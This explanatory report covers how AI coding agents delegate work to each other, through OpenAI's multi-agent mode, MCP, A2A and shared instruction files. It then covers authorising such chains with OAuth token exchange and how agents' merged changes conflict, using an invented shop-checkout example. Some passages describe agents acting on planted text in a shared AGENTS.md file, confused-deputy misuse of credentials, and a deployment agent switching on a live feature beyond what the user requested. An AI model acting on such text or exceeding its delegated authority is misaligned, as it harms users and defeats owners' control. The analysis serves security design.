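# Delegation between AI agents that change software, and how responsibility is traced

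## How one AI system gets another to change software

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Someone gives it a goal. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it produces a final answer or someone stops it. When the goal concerns software, the actions include reading files, editing code, running tests, changing settings and deploying a program, which means putting a new version into use.

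By March 2026, coding agents widely supported passing part of their work to other agents, according to the programmer Willison (2026). He gives a sample instruction for the coding agent Codex about a settings window that fails to save. Under this instruction, one agent reproduces the fault in a browser, another finds the code responsible, and a third writes the smallest fix once the cause is clear.

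A model changes files indirectly, by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service, and ordinary software around the model executes it. A call to edit a file, for example, might contain the names of the editing tool and the file, along with the new lines. An agent can bring in another agent in much the same way, with a call that contains a task.

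A parent agent gives an instruction to a sub-agent, which acts on it. Both act on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. A delegation is an instruction and the authority to carry it out, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A delegation chain is the series of delegations from the first human request, through any intermediate agents, to the agent that finally acts.

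In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind also argue that delegating a task means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. They note that requests vary in how specific they are. "Rename this function" leaves little to decide, while "make the site faster" may require the receiving agent to break the job up itself, and it can then delegate each part further. They warn that in a long chain, a small misunderstanding near the top can pass all the way down unexamined if every agent complies with any request that breaks no hard rule.

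Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores past versions along with the current one. They save each set of changes as a commit. To work without disturbing anyone else, a programmer or an agent opens a branch, a separate line of commits, and later merges it, which adds its changes to the main line. A pull request is a proposal to merge. Reviewers look at the changed lines, comment on them, and approve or refuse the merge. A log is a list of events that a program records as it runs, such as when someone changed a setting.

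### OpenAI's multi-agent mode, step by step

OpenAI sells outside developers a multi-agent mode for delegation and documents it in detail. In November 2026, the mode was still in beta. It worked with every model in the GPT-5.6 family, with GPT-6.1 Sol, and with both the Sol and Astra versions of GPT-6.2.

A run begins when the developer's application sends a request containing the task, a list of tools and a setting that turns the mode on. The service starts the root agent, named /root, and adds instructions that the developer cannot edit or remove. Under these instructions, the root agent leads a team and may create sub-agents, which may create their own. Whether to do so is up to the model. The developer can encourage or discourage it, for instance with a message that forbids sub-agents unless the user asks for them, but nobody has to plan in advance how the work is divided.

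If the root agent decides to delegate, it issues an action called spawn_agent, with a short task name, the text of the assignment and a setting for how much of its own conversation the new agent receives. The service creates the sub-agent and returns its full name. Names work like folder paths: /root/reviewer is a child of the root agent, and /root/reviewer/tester is a child of the reviewer. The agents have six such collaboration actions. (A turn, in the table below, is one stretch of work by one agent, and its context is the text that the model has before it as it works.)

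| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| spawn_agent | Creates a sub-agent and gives it a first task |
| send_message | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| followup_task | Gives more work to an existing agent other than the root, and starts or resumes its turn |
| wait_agent | Holds the calling agent until an update reaches its mailbox |
| interrupt_agent | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
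| list_agents | Returns the tree of agents, with each one's status and last task message |

OpenAI's description of followup_task does not restrict agents to using it on their own children. The name /root/reviewer/tester therefore shows where in the tree the tester started, but not necessarily which agent gave it its latest job.

The service carries out these six actions itself, but the developer's application has to run any tools that the developer has defined, such as one that edits a file in a repository. Any agent in the tree may call these tools, and the application sends back the result of each call. Over ordinary HTTP, the response ends once every active agent has finished or paused to wait for such a result. The application then runs all the outstanding calls and submits the results in a new request, so a single run can take several requests. Over a WebSocket, a connection that stays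 open, the application can return each result as soon as it is ready. When a sub-agent finishes, its answer goes directly to its parent in a message that the service encrypts, and the root agent combines what it has received into one reply.

One of OpenAI's sample programs asks for three agents to review a pull request, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The program keeps only the root agent's final answer, so the user reads a single review and can't see which agent found what. The data returned to the program includes agent names, but the program discards them.

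By default, at most three sub-agents can work at the same time. This limit counts sub-agents at every level of the tree but not the root agent, so up to four agents can be active at once. Developers can raise the limit, and the service sets no maximum. There is also no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of sub-agents in a run, so a run on default settings could still use dozens of them.

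Every agent in the tree uses the same model and has the same tools. Suppose a developer lists two tools, one that runs tests and one that deploys the program, and the root agent creates a sub-agent to run the tests. That sub-agent can also deploy the program, even though its assignment is only to run tests. The developer's application runs these tools itself, so it could refuse the call to deploy, but only if the developer has written that check.

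OpenAI recommends using a single agent when each step depends on the one before, or when several agents would compete to change the same file, table or setting. It offers this as advice and describes no lock to enforce it.

Other products set different limits, even within the same company. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* as it stood in May 2026, Codex allowed up to six open agent threads by default. The default nesting depth was one, so the first agent could create sub-agents, but those sub-agents could not create their own. The possible length of a delegation chain therefore depends on the product and its settings.

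### Inside a product, over a protocol, through shared text

In the multi-agent mode, one company's service creates the agents, names them and carries their messages, so that company can record which agent instructed which. Instructions can also pass between different companies' products over a protocol, a published set of rules for messages between programs. In that case, each company sees only its own side of the exchange.

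The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data that someone else runs. The owner of a service sets up an MCP server that offers a list of tools, and an agent calls a tool by sending the server the tool's name and arguments. GitHub (2026), which hosts code repositories, runs an MCP server that agents built elsewhere can use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, transferred the protocol in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, according to the MCP project's list of posts.

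The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the main change is that servers no longer need to keep a session open for each client. Each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and the identity of the client application. The project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number above 400 million. The protocol is clearly no longer niche, although downloads are a poor measure of how many people or agents use it.

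The next version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is expected on 30 March 2027, according to its November 2026 roadmap. The maintainers acknowledge in the roadmap that MCP's authorisation assumes a person gives consent in a browser, but the caller is increasingly an agent, sometimes with sub-agents that should have less authority than their parent.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing whole tasks from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and gives examples of its use, including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which can hand long-running tasks to agents inside other apps. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's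 spread, so its account is best read as a list of adopters, not as evidence of how well the protocol works.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a complete exchange between two agents. One agent publishes a card, a file at a fixed address on its web domain that describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent may answer at once or open a task, which has an ID and moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "input required" until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The sender can periodically check the task's state or have updates sent to it. The receiving agent returns the task's output, such as a document or a piece of code, as an artifact.

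The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the sender cannot see its model, tools, memory or plan. If the remote agent makes forty tool calls, or passes half the job to an agent at a third company, the sender may see only a task that is "working" and later "completed".

According to Ghumare, an agent uses MCP to work with a tool and A2A to delegate work to another agent. The distinction is less clear in practice. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often use MCP to complete it. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* also notes that a remote agent could offer one of its skills as an MCP tool. An agent that called this tool would be delegating work to another agent, perhaps with no way of knowing it.

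One agent can get another to change software through shared text, without any connection between them. The first agent writes something that the other later reads, such as an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) or an instruction file. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts a standard for such files, AGENTS.md, in which a project sets out its conventions and operating instructions for AI agents. Suppose an agent tidying up a repository adds the line "Turn on any finished feature that is still off." Agents from several companies may read the line in the following months and act on it, even though the first agent addressed none of them and no task ID connects the line to what they do.

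The agent that wrote the line gave an instruction but no authority. The agents that follow it change the software using permissions they already had from their own principals, so this is, strictly speaking, only partly a delegation.

### An invented example: the checkout

In an invented example, an online shop has customers in Europe and the United States. A user asks a planning agent to speed up the shop's checkout and does not mention currencies.

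The planning agent has one sub-agent, the cache coder, add a cache that stores prices the shop has already calculated, so the shop doesn't have to recalculate them at each visit. The cache coder files each price under its product number. The planning agent has another sub-agent, the currency coder, make prices depend on the visitor's currency. Each coder opens a pull request, a reviewing agent approves both, and the two changes merge. The cache is switched off at first. Then a deployment agent that belongs to another company switches it on.

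A product costs 100 euros or 108 dollars. The shop first calculates the price for a visitor paying in euros and stores it as 100 under the product number, without the currency. When a visitor paying in dollars wants the same product, the shop looks up the product number, finds 100, and charges 100 dollars. It loses 8 dollars every time a dollar visitor gets the stored euro price.

Eventually someone at the shop will notice the problem and need to establish who was allowed to do what. The user asked for speed, and it is far from clear that this covered changing prices or flipping a switch in the live shop. The deployment agent may have been acting for the planning agent, or it may only have found a line in a file. The shop also has to find out who wrote the code involved and what exactly clashed, since the reviewing agent had approved both changes. The cause could be the cache coder's choice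 of the product number, the currency change, the approval or the switch, and without any one of them the dollar visitor would have paid 108. Responsibility for the missing 8 dollars could fall on the user, the shop, the maker of the planning agent or the company whose agent turned the cache on.

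## Whether the acting agent was authorised to make the change

In the checkout example, the deployment agent turned on the price cache, and the shop began undercharging visitors who pay in dollars. The shop must determine whether the agent was authorised to turn on the cache. An agent is authorised to act if its principal permitted the action, either directly or through someone the principal allowed to pass on that permission. Nobody can pass on permission they don't have. If the user is a developer who may edit code but not change the live shop, no agent can get permission to change the live shop from that user, even through other agents.

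An agent may be able to make a change that it isn't authorised to make. The deployment agent had a working credential (a password, key or similar item that a service accepts as proof of permission), and the shop's settings service checked it and made the change. But the shop might have issued the credential months earlier for a different release and forgotten to withdraw it.

An instruction doesn't establish whether the acting agent was authorised either. Suppose the planning agent told the deployment agent to turn on the cache, but only had permission to edit code. Its message then assigned a task without giving any authority. The deployment agent may still have had authority from somewhere else, such as a contract under which its company turns on the shop's finished features. It would have had that authority even if the request had come from a line in a file, or if there had been no request.

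The user wanted a faster checkout and might well have agreed to the cache if someone had asked, but a guess about what the user would have said does not authorise the change. An agent can also make a bad mistake while acting within its authority. If the contract covers every finished feature, the deployment agent had authority to turn on the cache, even though nobody at the shop wanted American customers to pay the wrong price.

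Under the American doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act they never authorised if a reasonable outsider would have thought that the agent had permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider it uncertain how such doctrines will adapt to AI agents. They would prefer outsiders to be able to check an agent's permission instead of judging by appearances.

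### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions even if its code has no faults and nobody has stolen a password. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case, which Hardy calls nearly true, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept a statistics file in a folder named SYSX, and staff had given it permission to write to any file in that folder. The company's billing records were also there.

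Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file, which the user had no permission to write to. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the folder, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write in other people's folders, because users often have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in SYSX either, because someone with proper access to that folder might want output in it. A list of files to protect would need updating whenever the staff added a sensitive file. He argues that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two,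 but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the problem couldn't arise in this form. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in a formal model that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems based on lists of permissions.

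A chain of agents can easily repeat the compiler's mistake. If the agent that wrote the line about finished features in the instruction file may only edit text, it can't change the live shop, but the deployment agent that follows the line can. Every check succeeds. The settings service accepts the deployment agent's valid credential, just as the operating system accepted the compiler's valid licence. Text from an untrusted source can have the same effect if an agent treats it as an instruction.

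Agents also make the confused deputy problem harder. Tymshare's compiler received a file name in a fixed place, so a designer could at least identify which input came from the user. An agent receives a paragraph of English, and the model determines which files and services the job requires. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep expects agents to create more confused deputies and recommends capabilities. A capability would limit what the deployment agent can reach, but the model would still determine how the agent uses that access.

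### When every agent uses the same credential

The simplest way to give a sub-agent access is to give it a copy of its parent's credential. Suppose the user's login at the shop allows editing the checkout code, merging changes, changing live settings and refunding customers. The user gives the login to the planning agent, which gives it to the cache coder. The cache coder can now do all four, though it only needs to edit a few files on one branch.

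Each delegation makes the job smaller but leaves the login's permissions unchanged, so more of those permissions are unnecessary each time. An agent that also has its own permissions then has authority from two sources, like the compiler.

Copying the login also hides who acted, because each service receives the user's credential and treats the agent as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, warns that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. It recommends replacing this impersonation with credentials that identify both the user and the agent. South, the whitepaper's lead editor, is also first author of the paper on authenticated delegation.

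### A token that names each agent

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to their account at another service without revealing their password. The person approves the access, an authorisation server issues a token, and the application presents the token to the service. The token contains statements called claims, such as who the person is and when the token expires. It usually also contains a digital signature that lets the service detect forgeries.

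Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes how a program can trade one token for another. The standard, also known as RFC 8693, predates today's agents, but it fits a delegation chain well. In the checkout example, it could work like this:

1. The planning agent sends the shop's authorisation server the user's token and a token that identifies the planning agent. The server returns a token for the planning agent to use on the user's behalf.
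2. The planning agent passes this token to the deployment agent, along with the request to turn on the cache.
3. The deployment agent sends the server the token it has received (the subject token) and a token that identifies itself (the actor token). It also names the service it wants to use and the permission it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies the shop's policy and issues a new token for the settings service.

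The claims in the final token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "shop-settings-service",
  "exp": 1791331260,
  "sub": "shop-user-17",
  "scope": "checkout-cache:switch",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The first "sub" is the user the agents act for, and "scope" is the permission. "Act" is short for actor. The outer "act" claim names the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it names the previous agent. If the deployment agent passed the job to a third agent, the third agent's name would go on the outside and the other two would each move one level in.

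If the deployment agent had sent the user's token without a token of its own, the server could only have issued a token for impersonation, which would not have named the agent. Even when a server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the new token names both the user and the agent.

Under the standard, the settings service must base its decision on the main claims and the current actor. The nested names record the earlier actors in the chain, but Jones describes these actors as "informational only", so the service may not refuse a request because it came through an untrusted planning agent.

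A valid token shows the settings service that the shop's authorisation server allowed the deployment agent to switch the cache on this user's behalf until the expiry time. It doesn't show whether the action matched the user's request, because no claim contains the request. The token would be the same if the user had asked for the cache by name, if the planning agent had misread a request for something else, or if the deployment agent had turned the cache on a week too early.

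The identity of the acting agent is itself somewhat uncertain, because the standard allows bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If another program copied and used the deployment agent's token, the token would still name the deployment agent.

### Narrowing the scope at each hop

The shop can reduce permissions each time a token is exchanged. Let S₀ be everything the user may do, S₁ what the planning agent may do for the user, and S₂ what the deployment agent may do. The chain narrows properly if S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂, which means that no agent receives more permissions than its parent had. RFC 8693 allows this narrowing but leaves it to the server's policy. The standard suggests but does not require limited scopes and short token lifetimes as protection against abuse.

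A drawback of strict narrowing is that the agent at the top of a chain must hold every permission that any agent further down will need. The planning agent, for example, can pass on permission to switch the cache only if it has that permission itself. The shop could instead give the permission directly to the deployment agent, but then the permission would no longer depend on the user's request, and the deployment agent could use it for anyone who asks, as the compiler did.

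South compares token exchange with two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent restrict a token's permissions without contacting a server. The planning agent could add "only the cache switch, only today" to its own token and pass on the restricted token. This is faster than asking the server every time and better suited to agents that discover each other while running.

But such tokens are hard to cancel. If the user withdraws the planning agent's access, South sees no clear way to pass this on at once to every agent that already has a narrowed copy. Token exchange through a central server makes cancellation easier, though not automatic, because the standard creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The deployment agent's token could keep working until it expires, which takes a minute in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another. South suggests,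 among other things, limiting the number of uses, so that a token might permit only one change to the switch.

These measures could have limited the damage from a stolen or misused credential, but they would not have prevented the shop's 8-dollar loss. Permission to turn on one cache was enough to cause that loss, and a scope can hardly be narrower.

### Proof that the user delegated

South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let any service that deals with an agent verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. Their design adds two tokens to the ordinary one that identifies the user. The first describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The second is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to both the user token and the agent token.

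The user's signature is the main gain over RFC 8693, where the service relies on the authorisation server to confirm that the user gave permission. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal. In the checkout example, the settings service could receive the goal "make the checkout faster" with a request to turn on the cache, but a person or program would still have to judge whether the request fits the goal.

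The authors distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may read. They recommend enforcing the limits on resources, because ordinary software can check them exactly, whereas a model can misread a term like "sensitive data" or be tricked into ignoring a limit. The user would state the limits in plain English, and a model would convert them into formal rules for the user to check. In their example, a user gives an agent read and write access to a project's folders but no access to the financial ones.

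They extend the idea to pairs of agents. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes what the user has permitted. The accounting agent replies with its own interpretation of those permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. In the shop, the deployment agent might have replied, "Turn on the price cache for all visitors." This would at least let the approver compare the proposed action with the request. But if the planning agent gives the approval, the check depends on the same agent that may have misunderstood the user.

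South and colleagues acknowledge that the model can mistranslate the user's words and that people can overlook the error, especially in a long policy. They leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work, so this is an untested proposal. Limits on resources are also poorly suited to preventing mistakes like the shop's. The cache coder needed access to the price code to do its job, and any list of permitted files that allows an edit storing the currency also allows one that leaves it out.

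### Standards still in draft

In his whitepaper, South judges that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation while the user is present. They may fall short when the work crosses organisations, runs for a long time without the user, or serves several people with different permissions. The checkout involves two companies, so it is one of the harder cases.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, hosts many drafts meant to fill these gaps. A draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors can change or abandon it at any time. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed having the user consent to a specific named agent, but it expired in February 2026.

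Other drafts concern the history of the chain, which RFC 8693 records but gives services no common way to verify. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for preserving and checking that history. The sets differ in how much of the chain a service can see and in whether the chain is verified or only declared. An April 2026 version on the IETF (2026) site also specifies when the nested names become authoritative rather than informational.

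Liu (2026) considers an agent A that delegates to B, which delegates to C, and wants each delegation to preserve what the user authorised while limiting the next agent. The version of the draft on the IETF (2026) site adds a "delegation_chain" claim beside "act", which can include cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. With such a token, the shop could show that the planning agent had passed authority to the deployment agent, but not that turning on the cache was a sensible reading of "speed up the checkout".

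The drafts do not yet define the claims consistently. An IETF draft on transaction tokens keeps the "act" claim fixed from the start of the transaction and updates a separate claim whenever a new agent takes over, whereas under RFC 8693 "act" itself changes. A service that applied one rule to a token made under the other could identify the wrong agent as the one acting. McGuinness (2026) criticises the lack of a consistent format and proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

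*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines existing methods and adds no new claims. One of these methods, tokens that work only for the agent that received them, addresses the problem of copied bearer tokens. For access across companies, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) relies on an enterprise identity provider that both companies share, which the shop and the deployment agent's company may not have.

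An IETF working group has adopted at least one general guide, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and continues it under another name. The March 2026 version (IETF, 2026) requires a user to delegate authority to an agent that acts on the user's behalf. Services then take the user into account when deciding whether to allow an action. The guide mostly explains how to use existing standards, so its adoption suggests agreement on the general approach more than it provides a new kind of proof of authorisation.

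### Narrow scopes and too many approval requests

Critics of narrow scopes argue that people use agents because they don't know in advance exactly what a job will involve. An agent with only the permissions someone foresaw will get stuck, and one that asks for each missing permission will keep interrupting its user. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds. If each one needs approval, the analyst will soon approve everything without reading it. This is arguably worse than not asking, because the record then shows consent that nobody really gave.

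South and colleagues accept that users who get too many requests approve them carelessly. They propose setting formal rules in advance for common cases and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones. South's whitepaper adds that an administrator could set a spending limit and a list of permitted targets, and let the agent act freely within them. Alternatively, the user could approve a goal, such as booking travel for a conference, and software would turn it into specific permissions. For unusual requests, an agent could send a question to the user's phone and do other work while it waits.

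These replies are reasonable, but the difficulty remains in another form. Turning a goal into permissions brings back the problem of translation, and asking only about risky actions requires software that can recognise them. The whitepaper concedes that approving actions in advance for a flexible agent conflicts with giving it as little access as possible. Neither document measures how many requests these methods would save or how many bad actions they would let through.

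The checkout would be a difficult test for them. Turning on a cache looks like routine performance work, so a system that checks for risky actions might allow it without asking anyone. A rule that a person must approve any change to what customers pay would suit the shop better, but the software would have to detect that this cache could change prices. Even if the user's phone showed the message "Turn on the price cache?", they would probably tap yes.

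## When changes by different agents conflict

The cache coder's change and the currency coder's change were each correct on their own, and they merged without a warning. Once the cache was on, the two changes together made the shop undercharge visitors who pay in dollars.

Two changes conflict when each works alone but they don't work together. There are three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, the changes overlap in the text, so the merge fails. In a build conflict, the changes merge but the result doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, such as the one in the shop, the changes merge and the result compiles but behaves wrongly.

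### How a three-way merge works

Git is the program that tracks versions in most repositories, including those on GitHub. It merges two branches by comparing three versions of each file: the latest on each branch and the common ancestor, the last version the branches shared. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both branches made the same change, Git takes it once. If they changed the same passage in different ways, Git reports a conflict.

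Suppose the shop adds up a basket like this:

```
def total(basket, visitor):
    amount = 0
    for item in basket:
        amount += price(item, visitor)
    return amount
```

On one branch, agent A adds the delivery charge to the total. On another, agent B rounds the total to two decimal places.

| Common ancestor | Agent A's branch | Agent B's branch | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount = 0` | `amount = delivery(visitor)` | no change | `amount = delivery(visitor)` |
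| `amount += price(item, visitor)` | no change | no change | `amount += price(item, visitor)` |
| `return amount` | no change | `return round(amount, 2)` | `return round(amount, 2)` |

Without the common ancestor, Git would find two differences between the branches but could not determine which version of each line was new.

Suppose agent B had instead changed `amount = 0` to `amount = gift_wrap(basket)`. Git would stop the merge, write both versions into the file between markers, and leave someone to resolve the conflict. Choosing either version would be a mistake, because the customer owes for both delivery and wrapping. Git also reports a conflict if one branch deletes a file that the other edits, or if both add a file with the same name but different contents.

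### Why the two price changes merge cleanly

At first, the shop charged everyone in euros. The function that looked up a price was in a file called pricing.py:

```
def price(product, visitor):
    return euro_price[product]
```

The currency coder changed its second line:

```
def price(product, visitor):
    return price_list[visitor.currency][product]
```

The cache coder worked in another file, checkout.py, and added a function there:

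```
def checkout_price(product, visitor):
    if not cache_on:
        return price(product, visitor)
    if product not in stored:
        stored[product] = price(product, visitor)
    return stored[product]
```

The two branches changed different files, so Git included both changes in the merge. The merged program also started normally, because `price` still takes the product and visitor that the cache coder's function passes to it.

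The cache coder had written a test that turned the cache on, asked for the same product twice, and confirmed that the shop calculated the price only once. The currency coder's test called `price` directly and confirmed that the product cost 100 in euros and 108 in dollars. Each test passed on its own branch, and both would still pass on the merged code because the currency test doesn't use the cache.

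The loss also depends on the order of visits, because the shop undercharges a dollar visitor only if a euro visitor has looked at the product first. If the dollar visitor had come first, the shop would have stored 108 and overcharged the next euro visitor by 8 euros. If every visitor had used the same currency, nobody would have noticed a problem.

When the cache coder started work, a product number was enough to identify a price. The currency coder then edited a file that the cache coder had no reason to reopen, and after that edit the product number was no longer enough. Which of the two changes counts as the cause is a separate question.

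*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a very similar case. One coder adds a price cache and makes the existing update function clear a cached price when that price changes. Another coder adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. The changes merge cleanly, but after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the shop still returns the cached price of 100.

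### Detecting a conflict

Comparing lines with a trial merge is by far the fastest check. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) report that trial merges on a local machine took a median of 0.02 seconds, and 95% took half a second or less. The number of pairs grows quickly, since k open pull requests form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but checking all 190 pairs among 20 pull requests would usually take well under two minutes. The researchers also built models to predict which pairs would conflict, but they advise against using them when a project can try every merge. A trial merge can't detect build or semantic conflicts, though, and it sometimes reports a conflict when the changes differ only in formatting.

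Compiling the merged code detects many build conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) gives the example of one change that makes a function require an extra argument while another adds a call without it. A Java compiler would reject the merged program, but Python generally checks a call only when the program reaches it, so the same mistake in the shop's code could stay hidden until a customer triggered it. Compiling also takes longer than comparing lines, which matters if there are 190 pairs to check.

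Running both coders' tests on the merged code can reveal semantic conflicts. Xia, Wu and Park count a conflict only if a test passes with each change alone and fails with both. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with change A alone and with change B alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both, the number of new failures is

|F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

All three runs must use the same tests. Otherwise, a change that by itself breaks one of the other coder's tests can look like a conflict.

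For the price changes, this number is zero. To catch the conflict, a test would have to turn on the cache and request the same product in two currencies. Neither coder could have run a meaningful version of that test before the merge, because the cache coder's branch had no second currency and the currency coder's had no cache.

Static analysis examines code without running it. To look for interference, a tool can trace whether a value that one change alters reaches code that the other change adds. In the shop, the currency coder altered what `price` returns, and the cache coder's function stores that result, so the tool could flag the pair without any test. It would also flag the pair if the currency coder had only rounded prices to the nearest cent, which is harmless with this cache, so someone would have to examine each warning. Tools can also fail to trace data that passes through a database.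 Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that uses static analysis to find build and semantic conflicts, but they measured only textual conflicts.

Agents could also declare in advance which functions, files and settings they will read and write. Two jobs may conflict if one agent will write something the other will read or write. The currency coder writes `price` and the cache coder reads it, so the planning agent could have received a warning before either coder wrote any code. But if the coders had declared only the files they would edit, their declarations would not have overlapped.

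Two changes can overlap without conflicting. Xia and colleagues found two pull requests to Django, a framework for building websites in Python, where one changed the arguments of a function and the other added code that calls it. The changes still worked together because the first only added to what the function accepted. Declarations also depend on agents correctly predicting what they will change, which is hard when the instruction is as loose as "speed up the checkout". The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still lists resolving semantic conflicts in shared code as an open problem.

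### Textual conflicts on GitHub

The largest count of textual conflicts in agents' work comes from Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*. They started from a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without merging. Of the 107,026 whose merges they could recreate, 27.67% conflicted. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in two files or fewer, but the average was 4.36 files, so a few had conflicts in many files.

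The researchers tested each pull request against its target branch, which may have been changed by people, other agents or the same agent, so this figure doesn't show how often two agents' changes conflict. It also leaves out every pull request that merged, so the rate for all agents' pull requests could be quite different.

Conflict rates also varied between products, from 15.43% for GitHub's Copilot to 32.31% for OpenAI's Codex. Ogenrwot and Businge take this as a sign that the agent itself matters, but the rates aren't adjusted for the size of the changes, and larger changes conflict more often. Among pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines, 9.9% conflicted, compared with nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines. An agent that people use for larger changes would therefore have a higher conflict rate even if it worked just as carefully.

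In July 2026, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik published an analysis of 33,596 pull requests that agents made in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as two from Codex. Ten busy repositories accounted for 91.4% of all pairs, so when the researchers tested merging the pairs, they used at most one of each type per repository.

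Of the 747 pairs selected, 716 could be tested. Conflicts occurred in 119 of the 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%) and 48 of the 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). Many of the conflicts involved more than overlapping lines. In 26.8% of the reported conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, and in 15.1%, both had created the same file with different contents.

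The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% may exist because people use several agents in repositories that are more prone to conflicts, rather than because agents from different companies work together badly. In October 2026, Subramanian and colleagues compared pairs from the same repositories. In 60 repositories with a testable pair of each type, 17 of the same-product pairs and 26 of the different-product pairs conflicted. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), so the researchers no longer claim that mixing products makes conflicts more likely.

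In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had no changed file in common. This can happen because a pull request lists only the files changed since its own branch began, while a three-way merge compares both branches with their common ancestor, which may be much older. Suppose agent A starts a branch on Monday, other people change the main line on Tuesday, and agent B starts a branch on Wednesday. Agent B's branch includes Tuesday's changes, which can conflict with agent A's work even if agent B never touches the files agent A changed.

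To check this explanation, the researchers tried to apply only the agents' own changes to the common ancestor. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. So at least 48 of the 167 conflicts (29%) came from the history of the branches rather than a clash between the two agents' edits. The cause is still undetermined for the other 31 pairs because the researchers could not reapply the changes.

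Xu and colleagues call the July figures a conservative lower bound on all conflicts, because a build or semantic conflict can occur only after "a successful textual-conflict has occurred". They must mean a successful textual merge, since code that hasn't merged can't be compiled or tested. With that correction, they correctly describe the order in which tools find conflicts, and semantic conflicts do typically come to light after a clean merge. But two changes can conflict in both text and meaning, and whoever resolves the textual conflict may leave the semantic one in place. The October results also suggest that 19.8% is not a safe lower bound for conflicts between two agents' own edits, because some of the conflicts counted came from elsewhere.

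A textual conflict at least stops the merge so that someone can resolve it. Subramanian and colleagues examined 1,469 conflicting passages from pairs of pull requests that had both eventually merged. In 49.6% of these passages, the final code matched the later pull request exactly. Taking the later version, the earlier one or both would have given the right text in 76.2% of cases. The remaining 23.8% needed something else, as in the basket example, where a single total must include both a delivery charge and gift wrapping.

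### Changes that merge but fail together

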